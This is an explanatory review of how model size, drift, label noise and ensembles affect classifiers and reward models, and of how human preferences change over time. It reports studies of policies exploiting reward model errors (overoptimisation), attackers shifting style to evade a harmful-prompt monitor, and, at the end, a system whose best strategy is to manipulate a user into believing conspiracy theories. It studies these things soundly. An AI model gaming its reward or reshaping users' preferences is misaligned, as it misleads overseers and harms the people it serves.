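Psychologists have found that simple rules can outperform more complex ones even without drift. In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) describe take-the-best, a rule for guessing which of two cities has more people. It uses yes-or-no cues, such as whether a city has a football team in the top league. The cues are ranked by validity, which is how often each gives the right answer when the two cities differ on it. The rule finds the first cue on which the cities differ, picks the city with the "yes", and ignores the rest.

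On cities left out of training, take-the-best was more accurate than a linear classifier, a nearest-neighbour method and two kinds of decision tree, whatever the size of the training set. An earlier comparison found complex methods more accurate on large samples, but it included the training cities in the test, which favours models that overfit.

The advantage comes from lower variance. Gigerenzer and Brighton examine a version of the rule that re-ranks each cue in light of the cues above it. This version can fit the training data better, but it has to estimate more from the same few examples, and it did worse on new cities. But in an artificial environment with uncorrelated cues, the re-ranking version did better. Gigerenzer and Brighton conclude that simple rules do best when observations are few and noisy.

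The cities didn't change between training and testing, so the result isn't direct evidence about drift. An investment study that they cite is more relevant. It compared dividing money equally among the options with 14 optimising models, each fitted to ten years of stock data and tested on the following month. Of the 15 methods, the equal split ranked first on one measure of returns, second on turnover and fifth on a measure of return relative to risk. It has no fitted parameters that could go out of date, but this also means it can't learn from data.

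### How a simple model can break completely

Suppose a monitor measures how dangerous the information requested in each prompt is and how much the prompt reads like role-play. Harmful prompts average 1.5 on danger and 2 on role-play, where they score high because nearly all the first attackers used it. Benign prompts average −1.5 on danger and −2 on role-play. Within each kind of prompt, the two measurements are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Harmful and benign prompts are equally common.

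Role-play is a spurious feature because it correlates with harm in the training data but doesn't make a prompt harmful. A model that can use only one feature will use role-play, since that gives fewer training errors. A model that can use both does best with a weight of 2 on role-play and 1.5 on the other feature. The table shows each model's accuracy before drift, after role-play stops being informative, and after the correlation reverses because attackers avoid role-play while ordinary users take it up.

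| Model | Before drift | Link disappears | Link reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play only | 97.7% | 50.0% | 2.3% |
| Both features | 99.4% | 81.6% | 24.2% |
| Danger only | 93.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% |

When the link disappears, the simplest model drops to chance accuracy, while the larger one keeps most of its accuracy. The danger-only model is just as simple and stays accurate through every change, but nothing in the training data would lead a developer to prefer it. Restricting a model helps against drift only if the restriction leaves it with the right feature. Hand himself quotes a warning from credit scoring against letting any one variable dominate.

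### Models that fit every label

The usual advice about capacity assumes that test error follows a U-shaped curve, falling and then rising as the model grows. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) extended the curve to much larger models in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*. They used 10,000 images of handwritten digits and a model that computes N fixed random functions of each image and learns only how to weight them. Test error followed the U at first and peaked at N = 10,000, where the model had just enough weights to fit every label but was useless as a classifier. With more functions, test error fell again and ended below the lowest point of the U. This second fall is called double descent.

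At the peak, the model can fit all the labels in only one way, even if that requires extreme weights. A larger model can fit them in many ways, and the training method picks the one with the smallest weights, which tends to give a smoother function. Belkin and colleagues demonstrated this by fitting ten data points with 40 random functions and then with 4,000. The overall size of the weights, suitably scaled, fell from about 695 to about 159.

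Ordinary linear regression shows the same pattern. Take n = 100 examples with p independent, normally distributed inputs of variance 1 and label noise of variance 1. When several solutions fit, choose the one with the smallest coefficients. The error caused by label noise is p / (n − p − 1) if p is below 99, and n / (p − n − 1) if p is above 101:

| Inputs p | 50 | 90 | 110 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
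| Error from label noise | 1.0 | 10.0 | 11.1 | 1.0 | 0.11 |

When there are more inputs (p) than examples (n), each example's noise spreads over many coefficients and mostly cancels on new data. But the fit also shrinks the signal, and on average misses a share 1 − n/p of its variance, which is 90% with 100 examples and 1,000 inputs. A larger model therefore predicts better only if the fit's preference for small weights suits the problem. Belkin and colleagues found that it did on the images, speech and text they tried.

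The double descent peak can be a problem for small heads in practice. A linear head fitted by least squares to 4,096 activations and about 4,000 labels, with no penalty, would be almost exactly at the peak. A penalty or early stopping removes most of the risk, which is one reason developers seldom see the peak. Wilson's polynomial avoided the problem because it was penalised. Double descent undermines the rule that a model fitting every training label must be overfitted, but Belkin and colleagues drew their test and training data from the same source, so they did not test what happens when the data drift.

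### Larger models under input drift

*Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington, 2021) adds input drift to a model of the same type, with random functions and learned weights. The true rule is linear and never changes. The inputs are normally distributed, and drift changes how much they vary in each direction. The paper derives the exact test error, rather than an upper limit, as the numbers of examples, input dimensions and random functions grow in fixed proportion.

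They prove that once a model is large enough to fit every label, adding parameters makes it more robust to input drift. The exceptions they describe involve drift that changes the overall scale of the inputs, where bias can rise and fall as the model grows. They also prove that, without a penalty, error on the drifted data is a linear function of error on the original data as the model grows, so improvements carry over. An image-recognition study they cite found a similar pattern, in which a gain of 1.0 points on the original test set tended to come with a gain of 1.7 points on a newer one.

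This seems to contradict Hand, whose tree lost its advantage as the customers changed. But Tripuraneni and colleagues hold the correct rule fixed, whereas in Hand's data the relation between a customer's details and the chance of default could change too. Under that kind of change, called concept drift, a more accurate model of the old rule may be no better at predicting outcomes under the new one.

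*Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift* (2024) narrows the claim further by separating the few main directions in which inputs vary, which carry the signal, from a long tail of minor ones. If drift multiplies the variance in the minor directions by β, the model's excess error still goes to zero as long as β grows more slowly than R/n, where R is the effective number of minor directions and n is the number of examples. A larger model has a larger R, so it can tolerate more of this drift, but its tolerance for drift in the main directions doesn't depend on R.

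The regression example shows why the minor directions matter. If new inputs have nine times the variance of the old ones, the error from label noise is nine times as large. With 200 inputs, the error rises from 1.0 to 9.1, but with 1,000 it rises only from 0.11 to 1.0.

A monitor might benefit from a simpler model's robustness when users change their formatting or vocabulary. A reward model probably benefits less during policy training, because training pushes answers toward whatever the reward model scores highly, likely along its main directions.

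### Large models and spurious features

In the role-play example, the larger model did better because it used both features, but large models can also make things worse. For *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained image classifiers on data with a known spurious feature. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task was to recognise blond hair, and few of the blond people were men. On Waterbirds, the task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appeared against water. The researchers also built a synthetic dataset with 3,000 examples.

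They weighted the training examples so that each group, such as blond men, counted equally, and then recorded the error rate in the worst group:

| Data | Best small model | Models that fit every training example |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | above 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |
| Synthetic | 28.5% | about 55% |

Average error, by contrast, fell as the models grew, so a developer who looked only at the average would have picked a large model. The average is a poor guide under drift because a group that is rare in training can become common later.

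Sagawa and colleagues explain that large models tend to learn the solution that requires memorising the fewest examples. We can count those examples in their synthetic data. The spurious features point the wrong way for 10% of the examples, so a model that relies on them has to memorise 300 exceptions. The core features are so noisy that even the best rule based on them gets about 16% wrong, which leaves about 476 exceptions, so relying on the spurious features requires less memorising. A small model can't memorise either set, and the weighting increases the penalty for errors on the rare groups, so it learns to use the core features.

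If the groups are the same size, the spurious feature has 1,500 exceptions, so a model is less likely to rely on it. When Sagawa and colleagues balanced the groups, large models had the lowest worst-group error. Larger models did worse only when the groups were imbalanced and the spurious features were at least as informative as the core ones. Without the weighting, models of every size did badly on the worst group.

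Balancing the data can replace shrinking the model. In one study, most of the majority examples were discarded and a large model was trained on less than 5% of the data. It performed about as well as a small model trained on the full dataset, both on average and on the worst group. Balancing and weighting require the developer to know the spurious feature in advance, which is rarely possible with a new kind of attack.

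### How fine-tuning can damage good features

A developer who starts from a pretrained backbone also has to decide how much of it to change. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) compares training the whole network with training only a linear head. Full fine-tuning does better on data like the training data but can do worse when the shift is large.

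For example, suppose a backbone has one feature, f = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, where x₁ measures dangerous intent expressed in English and x₂ measures it in German. Pretraining has set b₁ and b₂ to 1. The true score is 2(x₁ + x₂), and the head multiplies f by a weight v to predict it. All the labelled examples are in English, so x₂ is always 0 in them.

If the developer trains only the head, v becomes 2 and the score is right in both languages. If the developer trains everything, starting from v = 0, training changes v and b₁ but not b₂, because x₂ is 0 in every example. With very small steps, v² − b₁² keeps its starting value of −1, and training stops when v × b₁ = 2, at v ≈ 1.25 and b₁ ≈ 1.60. English scores are still exactly right, so no English test would reveal that German prompts now get 1.25 per unit of danger instead of 2.

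The paper's remedy is to train the head first and then fine-tune the whole network. In the example, the head reaches v = 2 and leaves no error, so fine-tuning changes nothing. In the paper's experiments, this two-stage method improved accuracy on both the original and the shifted data.

The advantage of the linear head depends on good pretrained features. If pretraining had set b₂ to 0.2, training the head alone would give German prompts a score of only 0.4. Adding German labels to the head's training data couldn't correct both languages, because a single weight scales both their scores. Full fine-tuning could correct both by raising b₂.

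### A restricted head is not a small model

In the Waterbirds experiment, Sagawa and colleagues kept a pretrained image network fixed and varied only the part trained on the labels. The best version used 90 random features computed from the network's output. This is evidence for restricting the trained part, but not for using a smaller pretrained network.

The number of weights in the trained part still overstates its effective capacity if there is a penalty. For a linear head with the usual penalty on squared weights, the effective number of weights is

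Σ s / (s + λ),

where s is the variance of the activations in each direction and λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose 50 directions have variance 1 and the other 4,046 have variance 0.001. With λ = 0.1, the main directions count for about 45 weights and all the rest for about 40, so a head with 4,096 weights behaves like one with about 86. Raising λ to 1 reduces the total to about 29. The developer can adjust the trained part in this way without touching the backbone.

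The right penalty strength depends on the kind of drift. Friedman's advice to use a stronger penalty than cross-validation suggests makes most sense when the correct labels may change. When only the inputs drift, Tripuraneni and colleagues prove that the best penalty for an infinitely large model is the same with or without drift. For finite models, they find that a penalty tuned on the original data can leave a peak in the error curve, and that the peak disappears when they tune the penalty on the drifted data. The developer should therefore tune the penalty on labelled data from a later period than the training data where possible.

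Training a small model is different from training a restricted head on a large one. A digit classifier with 50 hidden units has about 39,800 trained weights, nearly ten times as many as a linear head on 4,096 activations, even if the backbone under that head has billions. The small network has to learn its features from its training labels, while the head can use features that the backbone learned from far more text, including some that may matter only after the data drift. The head can also pick up a spurious feature if the backbone represents one, so a developer still has to test it on kinds of data it wasn't trained on.

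## Reward model size with few and noisy preference labels

Developers usually train a reward model's backbone together with its head, so a larger backbone means training more weights on the same comparisons. According to the bounds for drifting data, this should make the reward model worse, but larger reward models have mostly done better in experiments. Some of the main experiments, however, used cleaner labels than human raters provide.

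### Overoptimisation as drift that training causes

Policy training shifts the reward model's inputs, and this drift can cause overoptimisation. Suppose the longer answer was always the better one in the comparisons. The reward model learns to give longer answers higher scores, and the policy's answers grow until they are longer than any the raters saw. Beyond that point, extra length doesn't improve the answers but still raises their scores. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses this example to explain why optimisation goes wrong.

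Random errors in the score do a milder kind of harm. If the score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed, an answer that scores 1 point above average is on average better by only

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

If the error has a quarter of the variance of quality, this comes to 0.8. A developer who selects for high scores then gets 80% of the predicted improvement, but quality still rises whenever the score does, so errors of this kind can't explain a fall in quality. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers moving outside the range the reward model was trained on.

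### How reward model size moves the peak

To measure the effect, Gao and colleagues needed far more labels than they could buy from people, so they replaced human raters with a fixed 6-billion-parameter reward model, the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each smaller model and checked the results with the gold model.

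They measured how far the policy had moved by K, its KL divergence from the starting policy. K is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the natural logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old one. At K = 2.3, a typical answer is about ten times as likely as before. The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest score. For this method, K is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

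The gain in gold score followed a different formula for each method:

best-of-n: gain = √K (α − β√K)

reinforcement learning: gain = √K (α − β log √K).

α describes how much optimisation helps at first, and β describes how quickly the benefit wears off. Each method has its own values of α and β. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it up to n = 60,000.

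Setting the gain's derivative to zero gives the best place to stop. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at √K = α/(2β) and equals α²/(4β), so halving β doubles the best possible gain. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at √K = e^(α/β − 1) and equals βe^(α/β − 1).

As the reward model grew, β fell smoothly for both methods, while α for reinforcement learning stayed about the same. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the reinforcement-learning gain peaks at 1.36 when K = 7.4. If a larger reward model lowers β to 0.4, the gain peaks at 1.79 when K = 20.1. Policy size mattered much less, and a 6-billion-parameter policy peaked at almost the same K as the smaller one.

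The theory of input drift gave reason to expect a worse result for large reward models, because policy training pushes answers in the directions that most affect the reward model's score. But the experiment scaled the backbone and the trained part together, so we can't tell which of them helped. The labels also had no random noise, because the gold model always marked the answer it scored higher as the better one. All the models were from the GPT-3 family and are small by today's standards. The formulas are more the starting point for later work than a guide to current systems.

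Gao and colleagues found that reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Larger models didn't need substantially fewer comparisons to start learning, though they mention other internal results that contradict this. Above that number, larger models generally improved faster. Training on the same data four times instead of once didn't change the gold score, but training on four times as much data raised it substantially.

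### How much optimisation the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one in which the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the most divergence the developer allows.

The formula comes from a simplified model in which the true quality of every possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For each prompt, a random share p of answers is suitable. The best of N draws exceeds the average by about σ√(2 log N), which grows very slowly with N. A divergence of K lets the policy pick the best of about e^K answers, so the gain is at most σ√(2K). M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and about 2pM of those suit a given prompt.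 The labels give no information about other answers, so the gain also can't exceed σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

K should therefore grow in step with log M. If K is too small, the policy can't reach the best answers that the comparisons have identified. If K is too large, the policy has to choose between answers that the comparisons don't distinguish, and further optimisation only fits the policy to the reward model's errors. For best-of-n, ten times as many comparisons justify choosing from ten times as many answers. The benefit of the extra labels is modest. With p = 0.01, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the upper limit on the gain by 17%, from 3.58σ to 4.17σ.

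Aouad and colleagues tested the formula on Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, using a gold model with 70 billion. They trained all the weights for one pass over 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 answers each. For each reward model, they recorded the highest gold score at any n.

With clean labels, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2%, 98.9% and 97.2% of the variation for the three sizes, from smallest to largest. For the smallest model, growth in proportion to M explained only 57.1%, but a curve in log M explained 99.0%, almost as much as the proposed √(log M) curve. Returns diminish quickly on either curve. If the gain is linear in √(log M), half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons is reached by about 10,300.

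These percentages measure how closely the results follow the curve, not the curve's height, so they don't show how much a developer gains by moving from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The theoretical limit doesn't depend on the reward model's size because the theory treats answers as unrelated, so no model could infer the quality of one from another. A pretrained backbone is useful because it can make such inferences, and the test on new prompts depended on them. Aouad and colleagues describe p as a rough measure of how well comparisons carry over between prompts. If a better backbone in effect raises p, one that doubles it would help as much as doubling the number of comparisons.

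### What wrong labels cost

Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment on the two smaller models with noisy labels, drawing each one from the Bradley-Terry probabilities implied by the gold scores. Of these labels, 33.6% differed from the clean ones. The √(log M) curve still explained 95.1% of the variation at 0.6 billion parameters and 96.3% at 1.7 billion. Their theory gives the same form with or without noise, but noisy labels require more comparisons before the errors average out.

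If raters flip a share q of labels at random, the average label favours the better answer by 1 − 2q instead of 1. When each comparison carries only a weak signal, matching the precision of clean labels takes about 1/(1 − 2q)² times as many labels. That is 1.6 times as many at 10% noise, 4 times at 25% and 9.3 times at 33.6%. This rough estimate overstates the damage in the noisy runs, because Bradley-Terry flips fall mostly on pairs of nearly equal quality, where choosing the wrong answer does little harm.

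*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that human raters disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts, and warns that reward models tend to memorise wrong labels. On an ambiguous prompt, the two answers may be about equally good, so a flipped label does little harm. On a complex prompt, most raters may overlook an error in the worse answer and so choose that answer. Collecting more labels then reinforces the mistake instead of averaging it out.

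Label noise also hurts accuracy more on some subjects than others. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on HelpSteer2, a dataset of answers rated by trained annotators, with growing shares of the labels replaced by random ones. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, declined gradually and reached 53.2% when all the labels were random. Accuracy held up best on safety questions, staying between 74.3% and 89.5% in every condition except the fully random one. It suffered more on reasoning questions and the harder chat questions. A developer who can afford to relabel part of a dataset might therefore start with examples of those two kinds.

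Noise also makes the outcome of training less predictable. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports tests of a small, fixed-size network that measured regret, or how much worse the learned reward's choices are than the best ones. With noisier comparisons, regret was higher and varied over a wider range.

It is still unclear whether wrong labels degrade large reward models more than small ones. Two of these studies used only one model size, and the two sizes in Aouad and colleagues' runs with noisy labels differ by less than a factor of three.

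### Where larger backbones help

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested a much wider range of sizes in *WorldPM*. They turned votes on StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, into about 15 million comparisons and trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on them. Each model was trained on each comparison at most once. They then measured the Bradley-Terry loss on other people's datasets, which they sorted into three kinds.

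Adversarial tests pair a good answer with one that looks good but contains an error or misses the question. More training data lowered the loss on these for every size of model. Objective tests have a verifiable answer, as in maths and coding. With more data, the smallest model didn't improve on any of these tests, the 7-billion-parameter model improved a little on some and got worse on others, and the 72-billion-parameter model improved on all of them. Subjective tests are scored by which answer people, or GPT-4 acting as a judge, prefer. More data didn't lower the loss on these at any size, and the two larger models scored about the same.

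Judges' preference for style explains part of the last result. Wang and colleagues adjusted for four features of an answer: its length and how many lists, headings and bold phrases it contained. After the adjustment, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion one, except on the GPT-4 labels, where it was slightly behind. The larger model had learned to give style less weight, which lowered its scores with judges who rewarded style. But the adjustment hardly changed the results on HelpSteer2, and even with it, more training data didn't help.

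Noisy test labels are another possible explanation. If a quarter of the labels in a test are wrong at random, measured accuracy rises only from 65% to 70% when true accuracy rises from 80% to 90%. Noise can even make the loss rise while a model improves. A model that ranks every pair correctly with a score gap of 3 has a loss of 0.80 on this test. That is worse than the 0.69 it would get by giving all answers the same score, because the loss heavily penalizes confidence on pairs with wrong labels. However, the style analysis rescaled the score gaps to fit each test, which should remove most of this penalty, and more data still didn't help, so overconfidence is not the whole explanation.

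People also have different preferences. If 60% of people prefer a detailed answer and 40% a short one, a reward model that gives each answer a single score can match at most 60% of their votes. Researchers can't distinguish such disagreement from carelessness with only one vote per pair. They need repeated answers from the same person, like those Keswani and colleagues collected in their kidney study.

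Wang and colleagues suspect that the voters on StackExchange and the judges in the subjective tests want different things. Their best-of-n experiments, in which reward models picked answers for two benchmarks with an AI judge, support this. On Arena Hard, where the judge is instructed to look for concise answers, results kept improving up to about 10 million training comparisons. On Alpaca Eval, where the judge is instructed only to pick the best answer, the 72-billion-parameter model did best after 0.6 million. Different standards in training and testing amount to concept drift, which neither a larger model nor more data from the old source can correct.

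The declining reliance on style contrasts with Sagawa and colleagues' finding that larger image models relied more on a spurious feature. Early in WorldPM's training, the model was right on 82% of pairs where people preferred the longer answer but only 57% of pairs where they preferred the shorter one. Accuracy on the second group then rose steadily. One likely reason for the difference is that Sagawa's large models could memorise the exceptions, while a model that sees each comparison only once has to find a feature that explains them.

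### A large backbone with 7,000 comparisons

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned ordinary Qwen2.5 models, without the StackExchange training, on datasets of very different sizes. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each model ranked correctly after adjustment for style:

| Test | 7B, 7,000 pairs | 72B, 7,000 pairs | 7B, 800,000 pairs | 72B, 800,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena votes | 63.3 | 64.8 | 66.2 | 68.1 |
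| Knowledge questions (MMLU-Pro) | 63.6 | 70.2 | 68.0 | 79.0 |
| Plausible but wrong answers (OffsetBias) | 78.9 | 83.1 | 83.4 | 87.9 |
| Harmlessness (RMB) | 72.7 | 69.4 | 62.9 | 60.5 |

With only 7,000 pairs, the larger model was more accurate on 14 of the 18 reward-model tests, less accurate on three and level on one. If parameter count were a good measure of capacity, training 72 billion weights on 7,000 labels should have been a disaster. On knowledge questions, the large model with few labels even beat the small one with many. On human votes the order was reversed, as one would expect if knowledge comes mostly from pretraining and taste from the labels. (The two datasets also differ in content, which probably explains why harmlessness was lower with the larger one.)

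Starting from the StackExchange model helped most when labels were scarce. With 7,000 pairs, it raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on OffsetBias from 78.9% to 86.6%. With 800,000 pairs, it raised the score only from 83.4% to 85.7%. The source of the extra comparisons also mattered. When trained on 800,000 pairs from a single site, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 76.7% on the RMB benchmark with StackExchange data and 59.5% with Reddit data. This difference is larger than any between model sizes in the table.

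### Two ways to get a score from the same backbone

A developer can get a reward from a language model without adding a head. The implicit reward of an answer is

c × log(probability under the trained model / probability under the starting model),

where c is a constant. Training on comparisons then makes the chosen answers more probable relative to the rejected ones. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared this with an explicit reward model, which has a separate head. They used the same data, the same loss and the same six language models, with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. The table shows average accuracy:

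| Training data | Test | Separate head | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Answers reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | Similar data | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths answers in another style | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The separate head did better than the implicit model on new wording. In a new domain, the implicit model did much better in one case, and both were near chance in the other.

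A single training step shows why. Suppose the backbone stays fixed and represents the chosen answer as (1, 0) and the rejected answer as (0, 1). The step changes the head's score for any other answer in proportion to the dot product of that answer's representation and the difference between these two, (1, −1). If a paraphrase of the chosen answer has the representation (0.9, 0.1), its score rises 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 times as much as the chosen answer's. The step therefore raises the scores of answers that the backbone represents similarly to the chosen one, even if their wording differs.

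An implicit reward depends on the probability of each word. Raising the probability of one word lowers that of the alternatives, so a training step that raises the reward of the chosen answer can lower the reward of a paraphrase. Razin and colleagues showed this with prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. They trained both kinds of reward model to prefer four ways of agreeing over four ways of disagreeing. On paraphrased replies, the models with a separate head were right every time, while the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time.

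Razin and colleagues found that an implicit reward model can recognise correct answers without learning to produce them. They tested this on a puzzle in which checking a route through a graph is much easier than finding one. The model recognised correct routes 99.3% of the time but could not produce any. This contradicts others' earlier suggestion that implicit reward models do badly because they have to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them.

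The two designs have nearly the same number of weights, so a difference in robustness can come from how the score is read out rather than from capacity. During training, a policy mostly learns new ways to answer familiar kinds of prompts, which favours a separate head. If the prompts move to a new domain, the results give no reason to expect a separate head to help.

### Accuracy on the policy's own answers

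All the accuracy figures for WorldPM and Razin's models come from fixed test sets, but a reward model has to score answers that change as the policy learns. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) measured accuracy during training. Its judge is a 26-billion-parameter model with a trained head that estimates the probability that an answer to a maths problem is correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor aimed to make the judge calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are correct.

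The last stage of the judge has very little capacity. It adjusts the head's probability p with the formula

reward = σ(a × log(p / (1 − p)) + b),

and only a and b are learned from the 1,024 labelled answers. The fitted values, a = 1.04 and b = −0.56, turn a raw probability of 0.5 into a reward of 0.36. Because a is positive, the adjustment can't change which of two answers scores higher. The researchers fitted it on answers from four other language models and then kept it fixed while they trained a policy of 1.7 billion parameters.

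Over 100 training steps, the policy wrote 25,600 answers, and the researchers checked each against the known solution. The average gap between the new judge's probability and the actual share of correct answers was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a judge with the same backbone that read its probability from the next-word predictions. The new judge's average reward stayed slightly below the policy's true accuracy throughout, so the policy showed no sign of having learned to fool it.

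Training with the new judge raised the policy's accuracy on a standard set of 500 maths problems from 72.2% to 76.8%. Training on the known solutions gave 76.9%, and random rewards gave 72.8%. The judge with next-word predictions gave 75.5%, which is too close to the new judge's result to tell them apart with one run of each.

Calibration failed when the problems became harder. A second experiment used only the 1,758 problems that the policy solved in at most three of eight attempts. On these problems, the average reward was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. The judge still scored a random correct answer above a random wrong one 89% of the time.

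This looks largely like a change in the share of correct answers, which was 36% in the data used to fit a and b. If nothing else had changed, lowering b by about 1.0 would correct the probabilities. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest refitting a and b on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems. So few labels can be enough only because there are just two parameters to fit.

The evidence is still narrow. The researchers tested their own company's model, on maths only, with a judge about 15 times as large as the policy. They didn't train a policy against an ordinary reward model for comparison. On fixed tests, an ordinary reward model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 26 million comparisons, scored higher on two preference benchmarks (95.1% against 89.1% on RM-Bench) but was worse at judging whether answers were correct.

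### Why ensembles help and where they fail

Averaging several reward models reduces the variance that noisy labels and random starting points cause. If each of k models has an error with variance v, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

v × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

Averaging five reward models with independent errors reduces the error variance to a fifth of a single model's. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.5, the average of five models still has 60% of that variance, and adding more models cannot bring it below 50%. Averaging does not reduce an error that all the models share, such as overrating long answers.

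In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested ensembles of reward models with 44 million parameters after adding wrong labels to the training data. The ensembles limited overoptimisation at both 25% and 35% label noise. In one test with 25% noise, they extended reinforcement learning to 10,000 steps and performance stayed close to its best. They concluded that their method removed the need to stop training early.

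Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) also found, in *Helping or Herding?*, that ensembles did better than single reward models, but the policy still exploited them because all the members made similar errors. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than those whose members shared a pretrained backbone and differed only in fine-tuning seed. That fits the formula, since separate pretraining should lower ρ.

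Pretraining several backbones takes far more compute than any other way to build an ensemble. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews designs that need less. One puts several linear heads on a shared backbone, which takes little more compute than a single model, but all the heads share the flaws in its representation. Another gives each member its own small set of trainable adjustments to the backbone, known as LoRA, and an earlier comparison found this more effective against overoptimisation than separate heads.

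A developer can also lower the reward for answers on which the ensemble members' scores differ widely. This catches answers on which the members make different mistakes. If they all overrate long answers, their scores agree and the reward stays high, so somebody still has to check a sample of the policy's highest-scoring answers by other means.

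## Human preferences that change over time

A larger reward model or an ensemble can learn more from the same comparisons, but the oldest comparisons may reflect what people wanted a year ago. Suppose 60% of raters preferred the shorter of two answers last year, and only 40% do this year. The developer needs to know why the figure fell before deciding what to do with the old labels.

### Four causes of the same change

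When measured preferences change, the raters may have changed their minds, or the developer may have hired different raters. If 80% of engineers and 20% of students prefer the short answer, the overall preference for it falls from 60% to 40% when the share of engineers falls from two-thirds to one-third, although nobody has changed their mind. New instructions that tell raters to reward thorough explanations could produce the same fall. The deployed assistant could also produce it, if it has been writing long answers all year and users have come to expect them.

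The comparisons and their dates are not enough to distinguish these causes. The developer can detect a change of mind only by asking the same people again, and can rule out a change in the pool by weighting the groups of raters to keep the mix constant. Having some raters judge the same pairs under the old and new instructions isolates the effect of the instructions. Comparing the assistant's users with similar people who don't use it gives some idea of the assistant's influence.

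If the instructions changed, the reward model should follow the new ones from that date, because the developer chose them on purpose. If the pool changed, the developer should decide whose preferences matter and weight the groups to match, so that chance changes in who was hired don't alter the reward. The right response is much harder to determine when people have changed their minds, especially if the system helped to change them.

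### Evidence from asking people again

Keswani and colleagues designed their kidney study to measure how consistent people are. In each session, participants judged 60 pairs of patients, and six of the pairs appeared twice in every session. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions, and 132 completed all five. The reversal rates of 6% to 20% are the shares of answers that differed from a participant's most frequent answer to the same pair.

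Random inconsistency produces reversals at any interval, whereas a trend makes answers differ more as time passes. To look for a trend, the researchers fitted a separate model to each participant's answers in each session and measured how often the models agreed. Agreement tended to fall as the time between sessions grew, but the relationship was weak (rank correlation −0.12), so random inconsistency probably accounts for most of the reversals over two weeks.

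Participants varied widely around this average. The researchers split them at the median on the stability of their answers and on the stability of the models fitted to those answers. The 147 who were stable on both came to rely more on the factor they cared about most. The 153 who were unstable on both kept changing how much weight they gave each factor. A Bradley-Terry model trained on one person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher in the unstable group. In three of the four sessions tested, the error rate for this group also rose with the number of questions since training.

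The Chatbot Arena votes cover more than a year and show a clearer trend. Chen and colleagues compared votes on 14 pairs of unchanged models that voters judged often in both 2023 and 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose for every pair, and from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. They also found that the same voters became harsher. Among 24,508 voter identifiers that appeared over at least a month, the share rose by 2.30 points a month when the same identifier judged the same pair. Newcomers were harsher too, with the share 1.25 points higher for each month later that they arrived.

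The rise persisted after Chen and colleagues controlled for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts, so harder questions don't seem to explain it. Voters also didn't become harsher immediately after seeing a strong model. Chen and colleagues suggest that people's standards rose gradually as AI improved. If so, AI systems changed what people wanted without being trained to. Following the same voters over time rules out a change in who is voting, but it doesn't rule out this kind of influence.

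### Which preferences to follow

One position is to treat people's current preferences as the target and give older comparisons less weight, as *Right Now, Wrong Then* does (Son, Bankes et al., 2025). This makes sense if people changed their minds for good reasons, for example because they learned that short answers often leave out important warnings.

Judging a system by people's current preferences makes less sense if the system can change those preferences. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. He currently values seeing one at −100, but seeing it would turn him into a believer who values each further one at +100. A system that judges each step by Bob's preferences at the time loses 100 by showing him the first theory and gains 100 from each later one.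 Over three or more steps, its best strategy is to convert him.

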